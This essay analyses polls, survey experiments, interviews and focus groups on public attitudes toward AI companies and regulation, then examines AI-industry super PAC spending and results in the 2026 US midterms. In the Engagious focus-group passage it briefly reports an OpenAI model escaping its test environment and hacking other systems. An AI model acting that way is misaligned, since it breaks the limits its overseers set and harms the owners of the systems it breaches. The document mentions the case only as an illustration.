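European polls suggest that a technology company's nationality matters a good deal to whether people trust it. In a 2026 poll for Politico in six EU countries, 84% of respondents did not trust American technology companies with their personal data and 93% did not trust Chinese ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026). Gülen (2026), in *EU survey finds deep distrust of US and Chinese tech firms*, adds that the 6,698 respondents were far more comfortable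 with companies based in the EU. European companies are usually smaller, which could explain some of this preference, but size can't easily explain why respondents trusted Chinese companies less than American ones. The question was about data, so respondents may have been thinking more of shopping or social media than of AI.

A research paper for YouGov by English, Posthofen and colleagues describes a more direct question about the companies' power. In late 2025, YouGov asked people in several countries whether to enforce regulations on Big Tech even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or to go easier to improve relations with him. YouGov also asked, without mentioning Trump, whether effective AI regulation matters more than letting the technology develop freely.

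| Country | Enforce Big Tech rules despite Trump | Go easier | Regulate AI even if it slows development | Develop AI freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 75% | 9% | 78% | 8% |
| Germany | 64% | 11% | 59% | 19% |
| Romania | 43% | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| United States | – | – | 71% | 14% |

English and colleagues accept that Trump's unpopularity probably explains a significant part of the support for enforcement. His unpopularity can't explain the majorities for regulating AI, since that question didn't mention him. American support for regulation fell between German and British support, so it isn't unique to the United States.

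Many Europeans would go beyond regulation and switch suppliers. Almost two-thirds of those polled by YouGov thought it a good idea to replace American technology services with European ones, but they were divided on whether it was realistic (Scott, 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). Euronews (2026) reports that willingness to switch even at a higher cost varies widely between countries. It also links Danish efforts at digital independence to American threats against Greenland, a motive unrelated to how many companies control AI.

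Reducing dependence on foreign companies and reducing concentration can require opposite policies. If every European government moved from Microsoft to one giant European supplier, Europe would depend less on the United States, but one company would still hold all the contracts. Pollsters could separate the two concerns by asking half their sample about "a few large American companies" and the other half about "a few large European companies".

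The Ada Lovelace Institute did ask British respondents whether the government should prioritise UK AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful products from abroad. Fewer than a quarter disagreed. Parker takes this as a sign that sovereignty matters to the public, but doesn't say how many people agreed, and some of those who didn't disagree may have had no opinion. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules, so wanting British companies to do well doesn't necessarily mean wanting Britain to loosen its rules to compete.

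Elsewhere, people seem much less troubled by foreign technology. In Japan, the American chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users over a year, and Morning Consult found that trust rose along with use. Pew found that Nigerians trusted the US and China to regulate AI far more than they trusted their own country to do so. Foreign control of AI may even reassure people who hold that view, though Pew asked about governments, not companies such as Google or Huawei.

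## Experiments and interviews on the reasons behind the answers

Polls show what people think but not why. Morning Consult, for instance, found that people earning $100,000 or more trusted AI companies much more than people earning under $50,000 did. Income might explain the gap, but richer people also tend to have more education, different jobs and more chances to use AI at work. A pollster can adjust only for the differences it measured. Asking people for their reasons helps only partly, because they don't always know what shaped their opinions.

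Experiments get around this problem by randomly assigning some respondents to read a message and others to read a different one or none. With enough people, the groups will contain about the same share of Democrats, graduates and ChatGPT users. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. Verasight did this when it named Bernie Sanders to only half of its respondents. But an experiment shows only the effect of what the researcher varied, so it can't show what turned someone against technology companies over the past ten years.

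### Choosing between proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of AI regulation people want. Participants chose between proposals whose features the researchers varied at random. The survey company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults for the study in December 2025, drawn from its online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with about 2,000 in each country.

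The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would regulate AI nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might have to choose between a national safety rule from the government and an international innovation rule from technology firms. Each respondent made nine such choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

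A marginal mean is the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose. A feature that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%, because people choose one proposal from each pair. Respondents saw about 128,000 proposals aimed at safety and as many aimed at innovation. They chose 56.3% of the safety proposals and 43.7% of the innovation proposals, a gap of about 12.5 points. The gap between government proposals (51.4%) and company proposals (48.6%) was just under 3 points, and the gap between international and national proposals was about the same size.

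These percentages understate how many people chose safety when it was up against innovation, because in some pairs both proposals had the same purpose. There were eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with an identical one. That left seven possible rivals for each, three of which shared its purpose. In those pairs, about 43% of the total, safety proposals won exactly half the time whatever people thought. The 6.3 points above 50% must therefore come entirely from the other 57% of pairs:

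share choosing safety when the purposes differ = 50% + 6.3 / 0.57 ≈ 61%

The same calculation for who develops the rules gives about 52.5% for the government and 47.5% for technology firms, and the result for Americans alone is almost identical. This preference for government is very weak, given that 61% to 78% of Americans tell pollsters that technology companies have too much power or influence.

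People may still feel strongly when the average preference is small. If 52 people in 100 always chose the government and 48 always chose the companies, the result would look much the same as if all 100 barely cared. Respondents also couldn't choose independent experts, whom Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted far more than either governments or companies.

The purpose of the rules mattered much more than who developed them. Lundgren and Tallberg's model predicts that people would choose a national safety rule developed by technology firms about 53% of the time, and a national innovation rule developed by the government about 44% of the time. Someone who objected above all to companies' power would presumably have favored the government's rule.

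The preference for government also barely existed at the start of the experiment. Compared with the first set of three choices, it was 4.0 points stronger in the second set and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Together with the overall average, those figures imply a gap of only about 0.6 points in the first set. People may have needed practice to notice the feature, or reading about one use of AI may have changed how they thought about the next. Either way, few of them seem to have started with a firm view on whether governments or companies should make the rules.

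Many respondents were probably not reading carefully. About 39% failed a rather demanding attention check, and people chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time. That is an advantage of nearly 12 points over the second proposal, almost as large as the gap between safety and innovation. This order effect doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. Preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check.

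### Where the preference for government disappears

The next table shows the gap between marginal means in each country. A negative number means people preferred the opposite feature. The last column gives the margin of error for the gap between government and technology firms.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national | Government over technology firms | Margin of error |
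| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 1.3 | −4.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Britain | 22.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| India | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 | −2.6 | 1.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 | −3.0 | 3.5 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Much of the overall preference for government comes from China. Excluding China reduces the average gap from 2.9 points to 1.6 across the other six countries. Chinese respondents may sincerely prefer that the state make the rules, or they may have thought that answer was safer to give in a survey.

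Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. South Africans' preference for them was a little stronger, but it is less certain and could be due to chance. Few less-educated South Africans took part, so the weighting counts some of them as up to 16 people each, and a handful of unusual answers can move the average. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. That seems plausible, but with only seven countries there could be many other explanations.

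The preference for government also disappeared for rules about the workplace, where the gap was 0.6 points, compared with 4.6 in policing and 3.4 in warfare. People may think employers know their own workplaces. They may also find it strange for a technology firm to write the rules for a police force or an army, which governments already run.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, which they describe as national, led by companies and focused on innovation, is out of step with public opinion. That combination ranks last in their model, with people choosing it an estimated 41% of the time on average, compared with 59% for an international safety rule from governments. But respondents also rated every proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the model's estimated ratings are about 4.5 for the least popular combination and 4.8 for the most popular. People mildly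 supported almost any regulation they saw, so the results don't suggest much anger at the American approach.

### Well-off professionals and everyone else

The experiment also found differences by social position. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of the three. The elite had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety and an 8.6-point stronger preference for government over technology firms. On these figures, people with none of the three advantages probably had little preference between government and technology firms.

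That result would count against the view that the backlash against AI companies is a revolt of ordinary people, but part of the gap may be a difference between countries. About 35% of the Chinese respondents and 48% of the Indian respondents were in the high-income group, compared with roughly 13% of the Americans, British and Germans. The elite group therefore probably includes a disproportionate number of Chinese respondents, who combined a weak preference for safety with a strong preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned the comparison when they registered the study, which is another reason to wait for someone to repeat it.

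### Distrust of companies and support for regulation

The survey doesn't show that people who distrust technology companies want more regulation, though they should if distrust were behind the demand for it. Before respondents made their choices, Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answer was 5.3. They estimated how this answer varied with confidence in technology firms, holding country, age, education, perceived risk from AI and several other characteristics fixed.

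People with high confidence in the firms scored 0.133 points *higher* than people with low confidence. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate would vary by chance, was 0.080. The difference was therefore about 1.7 times the standard error, short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. The paper accordingly reports no significant link, although its supplementary table marks the result with an asterisk that is supposed to indicate significance.

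A second model in the same table has a different result. It estimates the odds that someone scored 5 or more, meaning they supported regulation at all. The coefficient for high confidence is 0.262, about 2.3 times its standard error of 0.116, which meets the usual standard for statistical significance. People with high confidence in technology firms had about 30% higher odds of supporting regulation than otherwise similar people with low confidence. Neither model shows that distrust of companies increases support for regulation, and the second shows the opposite.

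Controlling for how risky people think AI is could hide some of the effect of distrust. Someone who distrusts Google may see AI as risky for that reason, and people who see AI as risky want more regulation. But even without any controls, the correlation between confidence in the firms and support for regulation is only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Something like agreement bias could also be hiding a real effect, because people who habitually choose high numbers would report both high confidence in companies and strong support for regulation. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that the heaviest AI users trusted AI companies more than others did and were also slightly more in favor of government involvement.

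People with high confidence in technology firms had a weaker preference for government to make the rules, though even they leaned slightly toward it. Trust was not randomly assigned, so other differences between people with high and low confidence could explain the weaker preference.

### What people learn about billionaires

Making people think worse of a technology billionaire doesn't necessarily change the policies they want. In *Billionaire Superstar*, Perez-Truglia and Yusof (2024) tested this with 9,013 Americans in January and March 2024. They recruited participants on Prolific, a paid survey website, and randomly assigned each one to one of five billionaires: Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg or Michael Bloomberg.

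Participants were then randomly assigned to read either a message about the billionaire or nothing. Everyone then chose a top tax rate for income above $10 million a year. People who had read nothing chose 42.5% on average, somewhat above the actual top rate of 37%. They also rated the billionaires as slightly more deserving than undeserving of their wealth, but not very trustworthy.

| Message | Example | Change in preferred top tax rate | Support for other taxes on the rich |
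| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luxury | A picture of Gates's $130 million mansion | +2.0 points | Rose |
| Fortune not earned by merit alone | Bezos saying that luck played a major role | −0.1 | No clear change |
| Earnings | Musk made $1,847,000 an hour | +1.9 | No clear change |
| Tax rate | The 25 richest paid 16%, a typical American 21% | −3.9 | Fell |
| Tax loopholes, added to the tax rate message | Borrowing against shares instead of selling them | +0.5 (could be chance) | Rose |

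Only the luxury message had a fairly consistent positive effect. It also raised the tax rate people wanted for large companies by 1.8 points. The price of the house hardly seemed to matter, since people who had overestimated it reacted about as strongly as people who had underestimated it. The earnings message raised the preferred tax rate nearly as much, but that effect had disappeared when the same people took another survey about a month later.

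The message about merit made people respect the billionaire less, and their belief that he had earned his wealth through honest and hard work fell by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 6. But the tax rate they wanted barely changed. Perez-Truglia and Yusof's explanation is that people see real fortunes as a mixture of luck, skill and effort, and find a higher tax harder to justify as long as skill and effort played some part.

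The tax rate message convinced people that billionaires pay unfairly little, but they then chose a lower rate. Perez-Truglia and Yusof think this happened because people dislike large changes to the status quo. Suppose someone believes that billionaires pay 30% and wants them to pay 40%. If they learn that the true rate is 20%, reaching 40% would mean doubling it. Someone comfortable with an increase of only 10 points would now ask for 30%.

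Before seeing the results, 81 academics, most of whom had studied attitudes to redistribution, predicted that every message would raise the preferred rate, by 5 to 10 points on average. Since they were this wrong about their own subject, political campaigners may also be overconfident in their messages about technology billionaires.

Even the luxury result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the income tax rate runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. The study also tested five messages against five outcomes, which makes a positive result by chance more likely. After a correction for this, the effect is significant only at a looser threshold than usual.

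The September 2025 revision has the same main numbers as the July 2024 original but a different emphasis. Perez-Truglia and Yusof originally wrote that "most treatments have a null or negative effect", but in the revision they report that one message had a robust positive effect and another a strong negative one. They also renamed the "luck" message "non-merit", which is more accurate because one version of the message was about an allegation that the billionaire had stolen an idea.

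The revision adds a survey of 300 people's emotional reactions, which weakens one of the original explanations. In 2024, Perez-Truglia and Yusof thought the picture of the house worked by provoking envy, anger or a sense of injustice. But negative emotions were more common in response to the tax rate message (84%) than to the luxury message (66%), and the tax rate message made people want lower taxes, so anger alone evidently isn't enough to explain the picture's effect. In the revision, they suggest instead that people find a picture easier to relate to than a statistic.

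It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI, because the study was about taxes and none of its messages mentioned AI or a billionaire's influence over the government. People might react differently to learning that a billionaire has political power than to learning that he has an expensive house. The fieldwork also took place before Musk spent an estimated $277 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and then took a prominent role in his administration. Half of the respondents were Democrats and only 18% were Republicans, though the study found no clear difference between the parties.

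If people are just as reluctant to change the status quo on AI, hearing that AI companies face few rules might lead them to ask for weaker rules than they otherwise would. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of respondents that five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, then asking everyone how strictly the government should regulate those companies. The 2023 Vanderbilt poll gave people similar information but had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the information changed their answers.

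### Spoken answers about AI companies

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) reports what 1,087 US adults said when a political polling firm asked them open-ended questions and recorded their answers by microphone. The interviews took place between March 23 and April 3, 2026. When asked how they felt about AI in general, the largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes. The concentration of power was not among them, nor was it among the categories Fox News used for voters' own descriptions of AI.

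Slingshot then named six AI companies and their products and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. This is consistent with a March survey by Alvarez and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the voters had heard of Anthropic.

People who did have opinions talked about ethics, privacy and whether the companies put profit before the public. Palantir and xAI got the most negative comments. A 75-year-old woman in New Jersey thought many of the companies were trying to do good things, but said that "profit is their bottom line" and that safety could suffer. A 39-year-old musician in California complained that AI was "funneling the money upward". Both comments are about what companies do and who gets rich, which is close to a complaint about concentrated power, but neither person said there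 were too few companies.

People's opinions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, depended more on what they already thought of Musk than on the product. When Slingshot quoted his warnings about the dangers of AI and asked people whether they trusted him to manage those dangers, a majority did not. Several respondents pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about.

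Anthropic drew praise from both parties for refusing to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A 62-year-old Democrat in Ohio approved of its defiance of the White House, saying, "I don't want an AI maker that will bow down to anybody." She admired a private company's power to refuse an elected government, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that Americans want AI companies under control.

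Several of Slingshot's questions are leading, although it presents its method as a way to hear people's views without leading them. In one, it told respondents that Grok had created at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women and more than 23,000 of children, then asked how they felt about it. The most common response was outrage and disgust, at 34%, while 13% said they hadn't heard of the incident. Much of the praise for Anthropic came in response to a question that first described the company's refusal and its blacklisting by the government, so many respondents may have been hearing the story for the first time, in a version that made the company look good.

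Even open-ended answers depend on what the question describes. When Slingshot asked about using AI in war in general, people leaned against it, but more people supported than opposed the US military using AI to identify targets in Iran.

Slingshot also chose which quotations to publish, and it has worked for one side of the debate. Slingshot Strategies' *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* describes how the firm managed the launch and media strategy of that institute, which campaigns for regulation. Slingshot's most reliable finding is probably that most people can't tell AI companies apart, since the question was fairly neutral and the result doesn't obviously help any campaign.

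Low trust in the tech elite also makes its warnings less persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about the risks of AI. In the first script, the reason to worry was that Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When Engagious replaced these warnings with a real case in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, both groups took the danger much more seriously.

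That is weak evidence that a real incident persuades people better than a billionaire does, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. It also gives no figures, not even the number of participants.

The groups' views on government help explain why Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment found only a weak preference for government. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted specific measures, such as making AI companies report dangerous incidents, more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

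### Bad actors or a rigged system

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) concludes that Americans tend to blame the harm AI does on individual "bad actors" who misuse it, not on the technology, the companies that made it or the market they compete in. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that researches how advocates should talk about social problems, says people see technology as objective and meant to make life better, so they treat any harm as an exception. It argues that this view leads them to underestimate the need for regulation.

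It describes other habits of thought that draw attention away from ownership. Many people imagine AI as an independent force opposed to humanity, so they overlook the people who design it and decide how to use it. Others think of AI as a product, so the unfairness they notice is that some people can't afford the best version.

These findings were published in 2026 but draw on data collected from July 2022 to August 2024. FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement lists 100 short interviews, half in December 2022 and half in August 2024, and six focus groups of six people each in August 2023. Three online experiments with 7,867 adults ran between July 2022 and March 2023. This research built on earlier interviews that FrameWorks described in a 2021 brief. The finding about bad actors may therefore come partly from people who had never used a chatbot.

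In the experiments, FrameWorks randomly assigned people to read a short message or nothing. Most messages were about bias, for example how AI that learns from biased data can harm Black and low-income communities. A few mentioned concentrated power. One told people that big corporations control most new technology, including AI, and use it to raise their profits while ignoring the harm. FrameWorks has not published a result for that message.

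In the closest published study, some participants read a comparison of AI to an echo. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher among people who read that AI echoes society's biases than among people who read nothing, and 6.5% higher among people who read that AI echoes the interests of the powerful.

Mentioning power may therefore have made the message more effective, but the evidence is weak. The experiment split 3,379 people among 14 messages and a group that read nothing, or only about 225 people per group. FrameWorks compared each message with no message, not the two versions with each other. Both results also concern whether people think biased AI is harmful, not whether they think a few companies have too much control over AI.

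FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to talk about the concentration of control in corporations, and says this increases support for regulation. The experiments asked about support for regulation, including whether citizens should be able to sue companies whose AI products cause harm, but FrameWorks published no figures on this in its brief or supplement.

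The advice seems to rest mainly on the interviews, in which people talked more about regulating the industry after reading about power. But one of the passages they read included a call to hold corporations accountable, so some of them may have been repeating it. In Perez-Truglia and Yusof's experiment, several messages changed people's beliefs without making them want tougher policies, which is a reason to be cautious about the advice.

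Slingshot's interviews seem to contradict FrameWorks' account that people don't complain about companies and their owners, since Slingshot's respondents did so freely in 2026. Part of the difference comes from the questions. Slingshot named six companies and asked for strong feelings about them, whereas FrameWorks began by asking about AI and its effects on society. Timing may also explain part of it, because AI companies and their chiefs have become much more prominent since 2022. Slingshot's interviews are the better evidence of what people think now, despite their leading questions.

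The Slingshot and FrameWorks findings also agree more than they seem to. A 43-year-old woman in Louisiana told Slingshot that Musk and everyone else at his company should be in jail over the Grok images. A 27-year-old man in Ohio called OpenAI "traitors to humanity" and wanted Anthropic to get a medal. Both judged companies by the character of the people in charge. FrameWorks describes similar reasoning, except that the bad actor is someone misusing a chatbot instead of a chief executive.

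People who think this way may tell a pollster that technology companies have too much power but stop worrying once someone they admire runs one, while people who object to concentration itself would still object, however good that person was. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher could describe the same powerful AI company to everyone, tell a random half that its chief executive had refused to put profit before safety and the other half that he had put profit first, and then ask everyone whether any one company should have that much power.

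## AI campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Groups that want light regulation of AI lost almost every close race they entered in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Nearly all of their losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when the Democrats won a landslide, and an AI company gave $40 million to the side that wants stricter rules. The losses therefore do not necessarily mean that voters punished the AI industry.

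### Who pays

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

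Its main rival, Public First, wants binding rules for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. The nonprofit passes money on, including nearly $10 million to one super PAC in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anyone who looked up the source of that money would have found the nonprofit's name, not Anthropic's.

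Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, come closer to the complaint about concentrated power. According to Gage, they think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, runs Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. But billionaires also fund groups that support regulation, including Chris Larsen, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency and funds another super PAC, You Can Push Back.

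Anthropic gave as a company, but Gage lists the Brockmans as donors, not OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees even gave to Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. The headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, is therefore only half right in presenting the spending as a fight between two companies.

Anthropic may fund the campaign for AI rules because, like Public First, it believes advanced AI could be catastrophic without regulation. It may also expect to cope with strict rules better than its competitors. Either way, people who wanted AI companies out of politics couldn't achieve that by voting for the candidates Public First backed.

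### Raised and spent

In *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker of crypto and AI money, White warns readers not to add donations, PAC funds and election spending together, because they are the same money at three stages. If Andreessen gives $1 million to Leading the Future, and the PAC passes it to its Republican branch to buy ads for a Senate candidate, counting it at each stage would give a total of $3 million.

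Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). They spent much less than that on federal races. The figures below come from the news site Transformer, which tracks the groups' filings with the Federal Election Commission.

| Side | Spent by late June 2026 | Spent by November 6, 2026 |
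| --- | --- | --- |
| Light regulation: Leading the Future and allies | $22 million | $27.9 million |
| Stronger rules: Public First and others | Nearly $28 million | $44.4 million |
| Total | About $50 million | $72.3 million |

According to the November figures, the pro-regulation side spent about 60% more on races than its opponents, although in July Axios described it as far behind the industry in fundraising. The figures may rise a little, since the groups' post-election reports weren't due until December 3.

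Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Subtracting that and the $27.9 million from the $140 million leaves about $92 million. Some of it probably went to things the tracker doesn't count, such as salaries, state elections and ads by nonprofits. The amount the network announced may also have included promises of later payments.

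The $250 million in several headlines combines spending by crypto and AI groups, and crypto groups spent $170.5 million of it, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). AI groups on both sides spent the remaining $79 million or so. That is somewhat higher than Transformer's total, presumably because the two trackers classify some groups differently.

Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, puts the industry's side ahead, with more than $29 million against $21 million for "AI skeptics". But according to the article, only two candidates had received more than $1 million in support from the skeptics. Alex Bores was not one of them, although those groups had spent at least $15 million to elect him. The count must therefore leave out his race, the most expensive AI fight of the year.

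These sums are small by the standards of American elections. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, and AI groups accounted for about 2% of that.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, the state legislator who launched Who Decides in September, had run in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him because he had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI.

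Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to know that it would go after anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First that it would help them if they did. Public First spent about $15 million on Bores, and all the pro-regulation groups together spent $19 million.

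Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favorite and got 39% of the vote. The groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Bloomberg and Leading the Future together spent about $18 million, so Bores had only a small advantage in outside money.

Leading the Future had helped to defeat the candidate it attacked. Public First could still claim that its policies had won, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised much the same regulation. But it could not claim to have elected a champion of AI regulation, which Kovacevich thinks was the purpose of the money. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

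The primary is weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Bores and Lasher largely agreed on the issue, so even voters who cared only about AI had little reason to prefer one to the other. The primary is better evidence of the limits of campaign money. The two sides spent $27 million on it, equal to more than a third of Transformer's total for the whole election, and neither got quite the result it wanted.

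### What the ads were about

Many of the industry's ads barely mentioned AI. Before the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups spent millions on Democratic candidates, but the ads mostly focused on fighting Donald Trump and supporting liberal policies, according to Fortune (2026). A win by one of these candidates therefore doesn't show that voters support the industry's views on regulation.

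The money became an issue in Illinois anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October, AI super PACs were changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

In South Carolina, Democrats made AI campaign money part of the campaign. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate she said that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, began calling her "Data Center Darline" and put up a website with that name. By Stan's count, Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million to help Graham, more than they spent on any other competitive race in November.

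One ad against Graham said that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations", which is a much more direct complaint about the industry's influence over government than most polls contain. The ad also said that Washington insiders had picked her. When Andrews described what South Carolinians wanted, she mentioned lower costs, an end to the war, and health care alongside standing up to data centers. Andrews's victory therefore doesn't show which of these issues mattered.

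### The results in November

Gage says that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in the general election, naming Graham's race in South Carolina and one House race each in Montana and North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as its only competitive race. Gage also lists the network's win in Florida with Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, separately from its wins in safe seats, which suggests that his race was at least somewhat competitive. Whether the network lost every competitive race therefore depends on which races count as competitive.

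The next table shows how the candidates Gage names did, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Graham (South Carolina), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania), Wiener (California) | Won: Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Marques (Alabama), Singer (Florida) |

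All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so the candidates' party predicts the results far better than the network that paid for their ads. If voters had been punishing candidates for the industry's support, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, and Moskowitz should have been in trouble. Thirteen candidates are too few for a proper test, but there is no sign in these results that, apart from party, voters penalized candidates for taking the industry's side.

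Hashim's statement that the safety PACs "won big" is therefore true only of the Democrats they backed. One of those Democrats, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. Public First's attempt to build support in both parties went badly, apart from Pete Ricketts's win in Nebraska.

A third group, Alliance for a Better Future, is a conservative ally of Leading the Future. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All three lost their Senate races. These were small sums for Senate campaigns, and the candidates might well have lost by the same margin without the money.

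### A punishment or a wave

In the Axios article *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, Curi (2026) makes the boldest claim for AI's role, writing that voters made clear they see Silicon Valley's ambitions as a threat to their wallets and communities. But the phrase "AI earthquake" comes from Brad Carson, whom the article introduces as a founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson also speaks for Public First, which had just spent millions on the election and wanted credit for the result.

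The headline also describes the vote as a rebuke to billionaires, but the same article reports that a 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires appeared to be heading for defeat. That result would show that hostility to the tech elite isn't enough to pass every measure aimed at them. Voters may not have opposed the tax because they like billionaires, since technology executives had paid for much of the campaign against it and prominent Democrats also opposed it.

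Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), in Time, makes the more modest claim that anger over data centers "helped fuel" Democratic victories. It is unclear from that phrase how much the anger helped, and there were many other causes. Associated Press' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (2026) attributes the Republican losses to rising prices, based on AP's own survey of voters. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) uses the same survey and reports that most voters seemed exhausted by Trump.

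Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and on the morning after the election Hashim thought they might end up with 56 Senate seats. In a wave that large, many Republicans would have lost whatever their views on AI. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost even though he had sponsored a bill to stop data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, won. Both had become more skeptical of data centers before the election, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

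Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record. Gage calls it "11 for 11" because all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost. Both groups targeted Husted, so the 11 losses involved ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

Nine Republican defeats are less surprising if the candidates were already vulnerable. If each had a 50% chance of losing, the chance of all nine losing would be 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500. At 80% each, it would be 13%, and at 90%, 39%. These figures are too low because they assume the races were independent, and a national wave tends to defeat candidates together. The groups presumably picked Republicans who looked beatable, so nine defeats in such a year aren't much evidence that their ads worked. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

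The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman in California. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, so his race is probably the best place to look for an effect of the ads. But this was only one race, and incumbents sometimes lose for reasons specific to them.

### Picking races

Super PACs can also make their records look better by supporting candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the largest crypto network, which told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%.

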